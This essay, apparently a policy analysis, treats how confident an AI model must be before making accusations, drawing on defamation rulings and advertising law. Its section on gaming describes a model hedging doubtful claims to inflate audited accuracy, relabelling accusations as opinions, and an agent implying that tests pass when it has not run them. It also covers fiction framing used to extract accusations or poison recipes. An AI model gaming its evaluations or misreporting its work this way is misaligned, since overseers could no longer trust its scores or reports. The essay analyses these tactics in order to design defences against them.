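American courts have had to decide when an opinion contains a factual claim. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) began with a brawl at a school wrestling match in Ohio. A newspaper columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match knew in his heart that the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about the brawl. Ohio's Supreme Court treated the column as fact in Milkovich's lawsuit in 1984 and as opinion in a school superintendent's lawsuit in 1986.

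The US Supreme Court held that adding "in my opinion" doesn't protect an accusation from a defamation suit. "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" still implies that the speaker knows facts that show Jones lied, and it can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". The Court asked whether the statement implies something that evidence could prove false. The newspaper column in the case implied that Milkovich had lied under oath, which a court could check by comparing his testimony at two hearings. Justice Brennan agreed with most of the majority's legal reasoning but dissented because he thought readers could see that the columnist was only guessing.

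*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) concerned a pharmacy company that told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug makers. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but that the opinion can still mislead investors through what it implies about its basis. If a company says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, it may mislead investors who reasonably assume it had better grounds. But the company needn't mention every contrary fact, such as one junior lawyer's doubts.

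These rulings concern newspapers and share offerings, but the reasoning also applies to an assistant's hedges. "I think the treasurer took the money" is still an accusation, and a listener will probably assume the assistant has seen some evidence. If its only basis is the user's suspicions, it should say so.

### When an AI makes the accusation

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) was an early test of whether warnings about errors change how readers should take a chatbot's claims. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT first told him that it couldn't open the document. After repeated attempts, it produced a summary that falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A developer could easily have classed the answer as a document summary, which sounds harmless, although it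 contained an accusation against a named person.

The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. A statement is defamatory there only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing "actual facts". The court thought a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's output that way, given OpenAI's warnings, ChatGPT's admission that it couldn't open the document and Riehl's experience of its mistakes. Within 90 minutes, Riehl found out that the accusation was false. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks such a weak case can't settle much, but notes that if general warnings are enough to prevent liability, suits like this will fail.

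A court in Munich took nearly the opposite view in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated publishers with subscription scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google argued users know AI answers can be unreliable and can check the linked sources. The court replied that the summaries made complete claims of their own that weren't in the search results, and made them without any sign of doubt. It ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, and Google said it would appeal. The headnotes to the judgment (LG München I, 2026) cover unlawful opinions about companies as well as false statements of fact, so relabelling the claims as opinions might not have helped Google.

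The Munich court's view of warnings seems more sensible for ordinary users. They can't tell from a general warning, such as a disclaimer on every medical answer, which claims to doubt. ChatGPT's message that it couldn't open the document was much more informative, because it applied to the summary Riehl had asked for.

The most important American case since *Walters* is still at an early stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools invented a criminal record and accusations of rape and stalking against him. He had earlier sued Meta over a similar complaint and dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In July, the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit against Google and postponed deciding what effect Google's warnings have until there is evidence about which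 ones users saw (Adams, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). The judge also noted that Delaware law doesn't require anyone to have believed the false claim, unlike Georgia law as Google described it.

At this stage, a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google defamed Starbuck. That test is closer to possibility than to probability. Adams therefore accepted for now a statement by Google's own AI that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about Starbuck. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, notes that Starbuck also relies on a chatbot's "admission" that Google had deliberately biased it. A model's account of its own design is weak evidence, and Starbuck will need much more to win.

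### What threshold do the rulings suggest?

None of these courts said how confident an AI company must be before its product accuses someone. Public figures in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. That standard describes how sure the court must be about the speaker's state of mind, and a speaker who was honestly 60% sure of the accusation might well escape liability. Private individuals usually need only prove negligence, which depends on how careful the speaker was.

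The Munich order works differently, because a German court can forbid a false claim even if the speaker was careful and 99% confident. This gives the company a reason to avoid errors but sets no confidence threshold, so the company has to decide how confident it must be for an accusation to be worth the risk.

An assistant's confidence threshold for making an accusation should depend on the harm a false one would do, whether or not a court would punish it. Developers shouldn't treat the American rules as a guide to good practice, because those rules deliberately protect some false speech so that people aren't afraid to criticise the powerful. An assistant answering a curious neighbour has less need of that protection.

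The rulings are more useful on what to do after a complaint. Starbuck says he warned Google before its tools made the statements he is suing over, and Adams thought this could help show malice. A complaint is also evidence that the claim is false. If people complain about 40% of the false accusations against them and 5% of the true ones, a complaint should reduce an assistant's confidence in an accusation from 96% to 75%. The developer should then block the claim until somebody checks it.

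### Three statements with several parts

Many disputed statements combine a factual claim with a choice of definition and a value judgement.

| Statement | Factual part | Definitional part | Evaluative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This treatment is safe" | How often it causes serious harm | How rare serious harm must be to count as "safe" | Whether the benefit is worth the risk for this patient |
| "That government is committing genocide" | What its forces did, and with what intent | Whether the word has its treaty meaning or a broader one | How strongly to condemn it, and what other countries should do |
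| "This stock is undervalued" | The current price and future profits | Which measure of value to use | How much return an investor should want for the risk |

Suppose an assistant is 97% sure that a drug causes serious liver damage in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, but only 80% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. With a 95% threshold, it can call the drug safe if "safe" means a rate below 1 in 1,000, but not if it means a rate below 1 in 10,000. More evidence about the drug can't show which meaning the user has in mind, so the assistant should say, without hedging, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A patient might reasonably accept that risk to treat cancer but not to treat a mild rash, and the assistant doesn't need a confidence threshold to leave that choice to the patient.

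The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that an army killed thousands of civilians from one ethnic group, and 70% sure that the government intended to destroy the group. It can report the killings without hedging. Under the treaty's definition, it can be at most 70% sure that they were genocide. But some people use the word for any mass killing of an ethnic group, and in that sense the assistant could be 99% sure.

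Intent is hard to prove, but it is a question of fact, so the assistant shouldn't call the 70% a matter of opinion. OpenAI's instruction to state clearly that genocide is wrong doesn't help, because the dispute is over whether these killings were genocide. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for such a grave charge, and its cases can take many years. If an assistant said nothing until the court ruled, its users might not learn about the killings while other countries could still act. The assistant should describe the killings, give the evidence about intent and report what courts and investigators have concluded.

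Suppose the stock costs $40 and the company will pay $3 a share every year forever. An investor who wants a 6% return should pay up to $50 (3 ÷ 0.06) and would find the stock undervalued, while one who wants 8% should pay no more than $37.50 and would find it overvalued. They could disagree about the stock even if they agreed completely about the company's future. In practice, the assistant might be only 60% sure of the $3. That is enough for a curious user with an L of 1, but someone about to invest their savings, with an L of 9, needs 90%. The assistant can give either user the price and the calculation without hedging, as long as it makes clear that the $3 is a forecast.

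An assistant that splits a claim into separate statements is still responsible for what they suggest together. Suppose it says that the treasurer had the only key to the safe, that the money disappeared on Friday and that the treasurer bought a car on Saturday. It may be 99% sure of each fact but only 60% sure that the treasurer stole the money, which nearly every reader will infer. By the reasoning in *Milkovich*, the assistant has implied an accusation, so the threshold for accusations should apply. If it can't meet that threshold, it should leave out the car purchase or say that it has no evidence connecting the car to the missing money.

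### Who should do the sorting?

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can test the model on each type and publish the rules | Can't foresee every use, and may prefer convenient labels |
| Deployer, such as a hospital that builds an app on the model | Knows the setting and the usual users | May lack the data to test its own rules |
| User | Knows what the answer is for | Has little reason to consider harm to anyone else |
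| Model | Sees the exact sentence and the conversation | May change the label when the wording changes |
| Regulator or court | Can protect people outside the conversation | Is slow, and usually acts after the harm |

The developer should set the defaults. The Munich court noted that only Google could compare the summaries with their sources and that only Google controlled the algorithms. But a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own rules. The Georgia court relied on testimony that OpenAI leads the industry in reducing errors. Goldman points out that a company this large more or less sets the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet that standard.

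Deployers and users can supply facts that the developer lacks. A hospital, for example, could lower the confidence required for reports to its safety officer, who will investigate before acting. A user should be able to lower it for risks that only the user bears, such as a bad investment. The neighbour shouldn't be able to lower it for accusations against Dr Marsh by calling them opinions. Regulators could require a minimum standard for accusations and a way for the people named to complain. They shouldn't decide how an assistant labels criticism of their own government, since a government accused of genocide has an interest in how the accusation is labelled.

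The model still has to apply the rules to each sentence, and the right label will often be uncertain. It can allow for this by averaging L across the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that readers will take "The treasurer was dishonest" as an opinion, with an L of 1, and a 30% chance that they will take it as an accusation of fraud, with an L of 19. The average L is 6.4, which gives a threshold of about 86%, so an assistant that is 85% confident should not make the claim without qualification. Averaging the thresholds of 50% and 95% with the same weights would give 63.5%, which is too low because it understates how much worse a false accusation would be.

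Developers can also choose types that people find easier to recognise. Before giving opinions their own threshold, a developer could ask several people to label the same few hundred sentences independently. If they agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, the threshold applied to a sentence will depend mostly on who labelled it. People would probably agree much more often on whether a sentence says that a named, living person did something wrong, and most of the claims that need the extra protection are of this kind.

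## How can the classification be gamed, and what would prevent it?

If opinions need only 50% confidence and accusations need 95%, people have a reason to call a weakly supported accusation an opinion, or to call an unwelcome opinion an accusation so they can suppress it. Companies have done both for decades, and a badly designed test can push an AI model towards presenting weakly supported accusations as opinions, even if nobody intends it.

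### Labels that lower the standard

Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, American supplement makers can make "structure/function" claims, which describe a product's effect on the normal working of the body, without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They can't claim that a supplement treats or prevents a disease, because only drugs can carry such claims. Often the two kinds of claim differ only in wording. *Understanding Dietary Supplement Claims* (2021), from the trade association CHPA, lists "Mood support" as acceptable but not "Helps ease depression", and "Supports immune health" but not "Prevents cold and flu". A shopper with depression could easily read "Mood support" to mean "Helps ease depression". The FDA conceded, in a rule it proposed in 1998, that the distinction is "not always obvious".

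According to the FDA's *Structure/Function Claims*, a company that uses the label must still be able to show that the claim is truthful, notify the agency within 30 days of marketing the product with it, and print a disclaimer that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim and that the product isn't meant to treat or prevent any disease. But the company itself certifies to the FDA that its evidence is good enough, so it doesn't have to convince anyone else before it starts selling.

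The disclaimer may also become harder to notice. In December 2025, the FDA told the industry that it didn't intend to enforce the rule requiring the disclaimer on every panel that carries such a claim, and admitted that it had rarely, if ever, enforced it. The trade association CRN (2026) has petitioned for a permanent rule allowing a single boxed disclaimer if the other panels refer to it.

Advertisers can avoid the need for evidence by being vague. Lawyers use the word "puffery" for boasts that no reasonable buyer would take as fact, such as "the best coffee in the world". US advertising law requires evidence only for objective claims, so a company that can't show its batteries outlast a rival's can call them "unbeatable" without evidence.

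"Forward-looking statement" is another label that protects a claim. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives American public companies a "safe harbour" for these statements, which include profit predictions. Investors who sue over a wrong prediction will generally lose if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove it knew the prediction was false. The company doesn't have to show that it had good grounds. This protection is sensible, because companies would probably stop publishing forecasts if they risked a lawsuit over every one they missed. But a forecast can also contain a claim about the present, as "We expect our strong sales to continue" does by claiming that sales are strong now.

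An AI agent that hasn't run a program's tests can also obscure the difference between a forecast and a report by writing "The tests should pass now", which a hurried user could take to mean that the tests have passed.

### Standards that block unwelcome claims

In January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They argued there was no proof that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. In the same advertisement, they wrote, without offering proof, that they believed their products weren't harmful to health. They demanded proof only of the claim that would hurt sales. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a memo summing up the strategy.

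Smokers didn't need proof that cigarettes cause cancer to make a sensible decision about quitting. Suppose a smoker who quits loses 1 point if cigarettes don't cause cancer and gains 20 points if they do. Quitting is then the better choice if the probability that they do is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The tobacco companies asked for conclusive proof, which is closer to the standard of a criminal trial.

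The writer Scott Alexander calls this tactic an isolated demand for rigor. His Slate Star Codex post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief. He tells ranchers that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow he took isn't the one they owned, but he ignores this theory when he deposits his money at a bank. Alexander also describes a "Science Czar" who hears that a study has found benefits from a minimum wage, with a p-value below 0.05. The Czar asks for 0.01, then for a randomised trial, then for evidence that nobody has hidden contrary results. Each request is reasonable, but when a study of six restaurants finds a statistically insignificant trend in the other direction, the Czar declares the question settled.

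Alexander's test is whether people apply the same standard to claims they like. The test needs care because two claims can deserve different standards. A drug regulator may reasonably require a large trial before accepting that a medicine works, but warn doctors about a possible fatal side effect after a few reports, because missing the side effect would be much worse than a false alarm. But nothing about the consequences of error explains why the Czar should scrutinize evidence against the minimum wage so much less.

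An AI developer could game the classification by labeling criticism of its own products as accusations, which need 99% confidence, and criticism of a rival's products as consumer information, which needs 80%. An outsider could detect this by giving the assistant the same evidence twice, changing only which company it names. If the answers are more cautious when the evidence names the developer, the developer should have to explain why.

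### When "I think" removes a claim from the test

Suppose a model makes 100 claims. It gets 95% of 70 right and 55% of the other 30, for an average of 83 right answers. Its developer measures accuracy by grading only claims stated without a hedge. If the model puts "I think" in front of the 30 doubtful claims, its measured accuracy rises from 83% to 95%, even though the claims are no more accurate than before.

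The hedges may help users, who then know roughly which claims to check. But the test doesn't measure the accuracy of the hedged claims, so the score would still be 95% if all 30 were false. The model could raise the score further by hedging some of the first 70 as well.

Changing a claim's type can let a model pass an audit it would otherwise fail. Suppose an auditor requires 90% of accusations and 50% of opinions to be right. If all 100 of a model's claims count as accusations, it fails because only 83% are right. If the 30 doubtful ones count as opinions instead, it passes both tests.

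Many existing tests reward guessing, so they seem to encourage models to hedge too little. Consistent with this, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a finding by Ulmer and colleagues (2025) that models hedge too little because they put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing doubt. If developers replaced these tests with ones that didn't score hedged claims, models could easily end up hedging too much. In both cases, a model's wording would depend more on the scoring rule than on its confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also describe a fine-tuning method, from Eikema and colleagues (2025), that brought models' hedges closer to their confidence.

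### Performed hesitancy

Some hedges don't express doubt about anything in particular. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) calls these "performed hesitancy". An example is calling a relationship "deeply nuanced" without saying what is uncertain or why. By contrast, a reader of "judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond" can see what the doubt is based on.

Bakhshi compared 75 essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with 150 human essays published before November 2022, half by experts and half by other people. The models' essays contained 11.4 signs of performed hesitancy per 100 sentences, compared with 5.7 for the experts and 5.8 for the other writers. The models also used 24.2 ordinary hedges and references to evidence per 100 sentences, fewer than the experts (28.3) but more than the other writers (18.2). They left the question open at the end of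 24% of their essays, while the experts did so in under 3%.

Bakhshi also measured the gap between an essay's rhetoric and its grounding. The formula multiplies the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, such as lists of three, by the rate of performed hesitancy, then divides by 1 plus the rate of genuine markers. The models averaged 0.017 and the experts 0.009. However, the average rates of genuine markers would put the divisor between about 1.18 and 1.28 for every group, so nearly all of the difference comes from rhetoric and performed hesitancy.

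None of this shows whether the essays were right. "Probably" counts as a genuine marker even before a claim that is almost certainly false, and "It depends on how one defines causation" counts as performed even though it may be true. A language model assigned the labels, and Bakhshi didn't formally check their reliability against human readers. The prompt also told the models, but not the human writers, to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have increased it.

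People often hedge for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research in which speakers hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or teacher, and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. An assistant trained on human writing may pick up these habits. They also make its answers hard to grade, because a remark such as "This is a complex issue" contains no error that an accuracy test could penalise.

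### Fiction and blanket disclaimers

Users can choose a convenient label too. Because OpenAI and Anthropic let their models write false statements in fiction, a user could ask for a "story" in which a real doctor, Dr Marsh, gives a patient ten times the normal dose, then post it online without saying it is fiction. A user could get a similar answer by asking, "Hypothetically, how would the treasurer have taken the money?"

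The assistant can ask what harm the text would do if someone removed the fiction label. A story accusing a real doctor could ruin a career, so the assistant should use an invented name or apply its usual standard for accusations. In a scene where a parent measures out medicine, it can usually leave out the dose.

A higher confidence threshold won't help when the danger comes from true information. If someone asks for a working poison recipe "for a thriller", requiring 99% confidence would make the answer more dangerous, because a correct recipe is more likely to kill someone than a wrong one. The developer needs a separate rule against giving such recipes.

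Businesses that build products on a model may prefer to put one disclaimer on everything. The disclaimer can help in court, as OpenAI's warnings did in the *Walters* case, but users learn very little from it. If all 100 claims in the earlier example carry the same warning, a reader has no reason to be more or less than 83% confident in any of them. If only the 30 doubtful claims carry it, the reader can learn to be 55% confident in those and 95% confident in the others.

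The Federal Trade Commission, which regulates most American advertising, gives an example that could apply to many AI health apps. A company claims that its phone app treats acne with flashing lights. Directly below, in print of the same size, it adds that the app is "for entertainment purposes only" and isn't intended to treat any medical condition. The agency's staff consider the disclaimer ineffective because it contradicts the claim. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises an AI doctor shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by adding that nothing the AI says is medical advice.

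### Judging the overall impression

The FTC guards against relabelling mainly by looking at what an advertisement as a whole leads people to believe. The term "structure/function" has no legal significance when the FTC decides whether a claim has enough evidence. If an ad for a supplement called "Cold Away" promises a healthy nose and throat in winter, beside pictures of people sneezing, the company needs evidence that the supplement prevents colds. If an ad has several reasonable interpretations, the company needs evidence for each. The FTC has found that an ad can be deceptive if it misleads 10% to 22% of consumers.

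According to the FTC's guidance, a vague hedge such as "may" or "helps" isn't enough to correct a misleading impression, and consumers are likely to hear "promising" and "preliminary" as praise. A blunter statement can work. For example, an ad claiming that people have long used a tea for digestion could add, "There is no scientific evidence that it works." But the guidance warns companies not to advertise folk remedies for cancer even with a clear disclaimer, because a desperate patient may ignore the disclaimer and delay proper treatment. In the earlier formula, L is so large here that even a hedged claim does more harm than good.

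*POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Judge Srinivasan, 2015) describes a company that advertised its pomegranate juice with a claim of a 30% reduction in arterial plaque. The figure came from a study in which ten patients drank the juice and nine didn't. Two later trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference, but the company kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning them. Its later ads called some of its other studies "preliminary" or "promising". The FTC decided that these words didn't change the overall impression that science had shown the juice to work, and the court agreed.

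The main drawback is that people can disagree about an overall impression. Of the 43 ads and promotional items in the complaint, an administrative judge found 19 deceptive, while four of the five commissioners found 36 to be false or misleading. A company can't be sure in advance whether an ad will be judged deceptive, and may drop true claims to be safe.

This approach is also more expensive for an AI developer than for an advertiser, because an advertiser can survey consumers about one ad and then run it for months, while an assistant writes a new answer every time. A developer could instead show people a random sample of answers and ask what each one claims and how sure it sounds. If 15% of readers think "Dr Marsh was on duty when the overdose happened" accuses Dr Marsh, the developer should treat it as an accusation.

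### Who has to justify the label?

When it is unclear which label fits, a developer could apply the stricter one until somebody justifies the laxer one. American law does the reverse for supplements by letting a company start selling them on its own assurance. In *‘Not prescription drugs’*, Stern (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians has proposed requiring approval before supplements go on sale. The industry's trade associations rejected the idea, arguing that vitamins and herbs aren't prescription drugs.

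Stricter rules can suppress true information. The FTC had ordered the pomegranate company to have at least two randomised trials before claiming that its products treat or prevent any disease. The court accepted a requirement for one trial but rejected the blanket demand for two. It reasoned that even if every expert considered a single large, well-designed trial conclusive, the order would have made the company call the evidence inconclusive or say that more research was necessary. A compulsory hedge can therefore mislead too. Kelley Drye's *Misguided*, by lawyers who advise companies, argues more generally that the FTC now applies a drug-level standard to products that aren't drugs.

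For an assistant, the harm falls mostly on honest users. Suppose 100 people ask for a dose "for a novel", and the assistant is 85% sure of the dose. Under the scoring used earlier, a flat answer scores 0.70 for a real novelist and -2.00 for a parent pretending to be one. A hedged answer scores 0.55 and -0.26. The flat answer is better overall only if fewer than about 8 of the 100 are pretending parents. That may be true at first, but more parents will probably pretend once people learn that mentioning a novel gets them a flat answer.

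Requiring whoever wants the laxer label to justify it also makes unwelcome claims easier to block. Tobacco companies would have welcomed a rule that their critics had to justify anything less than conclusive proof. Anyone who wants a stricter standard than usual should therefore have to justify that too, which is possible only if there is a usual standard.

### Publishing the standard in advance

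The FTC expects researchers to specify what they will measure before a trial starts. One of the pomegranate company's studies used two questionnaires to test whether the juice helped men with erectile dysfunction. The validated questionnaire gave a p-value of 0.72, which is no evidence of a benefit. On the other, a single unvalidated question, 47% of men reported an improvement with the juice and 32% with a placebo (p = 0.058). The company's press release mentioned both questionnaires but gave only the second result. If the company had publicly committed to the validated questionnaire before the trial, anyone could have seen that the main result was missing.

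A published threshold restrains a developer in the same way. If OpenAI or Anthropic announced that its models would need 95% confidence to accuse a named person, it couldn't quietly require 99% when the person was one of its executives. The Science Czar would likewise have had to set a p-value threshold before seeing which side the evidence supported.

But people can learn from published rules how to evade them. CHPA's lists help honest companies obey the law, but a company with weak evidence can also use them to find the phrase "Mood support." A developer can reduce this problem by publishing the thresholds and the definition of each type of claim while keeping its test questions secret. It should also expect to revise the definitions and publicly explain each change, since people will find wordings it didn't foresee.

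### Scoring hedged claims and auditing the labels

The "I think" trick stops working if the test also scores hedged claims. The table applies the earlier scores to the model with 70 reliable claims and 30 doubtful ones. A flat claim earns 1 point if right and loses L if wrong, while a hedged claim earns 0.7 if right and loses 0.3L if wrong.

| What the model does with the 30 doubtful claims | Accuracy of its flat claims | Total score if L = 1 | Total score if L = 9 |
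|---|---|---|---|
| States them flatly | 83% | 66.0 | −70.0 |
| Hedges them | 95% | 70.5 | 10.1 |
| Withholds them | 95% | 63.0 | 35.0 |

Accuracy is the same whether the model hedges or withholds the doubtful claims, but the total scores show which it should do. Hedging is best for film trivia, where L is 1, but the model should withhold the doubtful claims when L is 9.

This method needs someone to decide how much a hedge reduces both the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one. A developer can also convert hedges into probabilities and compare those with whether the claims were correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to judge, from a statement's hedging words, how likely the speaker seemed to think it was. The method extracted a figure from 99.85% of sentences, and phrases such as "almost certain"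 consistently got higher figures than "unlikely". That distinction is easy to make, so it doesn't show that the model reads "probably" and "I think" as people do. If developers used such a judge in training, the model being trained could also learn to use phrases that the judge misreads. Performed hesitancy contains no claim to score, so an answer that says only that a question is complex should count as an abstention.

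Developers should also report the accuracy and number of claims for each label. "95% right on 70 flat claims, 55% right on 30 hedged ones" is much harder to misread than "95% accurate". If a new version scores better but hedges three times as many claims, readers can see where the improvement may have come from.

Even this wouldn't catch the model that moved 30 accusations into the opinion category, because the claims in each category met that category's standard. To detect the move, independent reviewers would have to label a sample of the claims without seeing the model's or developer's labels. A developer could then fail the audit for having too many accusations under "opinion", even if the accusations were accurate.

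Such audits take a lot of work. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of a model's flat dose claims are wrong, an auditor needs a random sample of about 300 without a single error. Doing this for 20 types of claim means checking about 6,000 answers, and the auditor has to repeat the work when the model changes. Skipping the checks is risky, though. Britain has detailed rules on health claims in advertising, but the advertising regulator's own analysis found that supplement and wellness ads often broke them (Nicolle, 2026, *Thousands of supplement ads at risk of non-compliance, ASA investigation finds*). Auditors with a limited budget should start with the labels that carry the lowest thresholds, because people have the most reason to misuse those.
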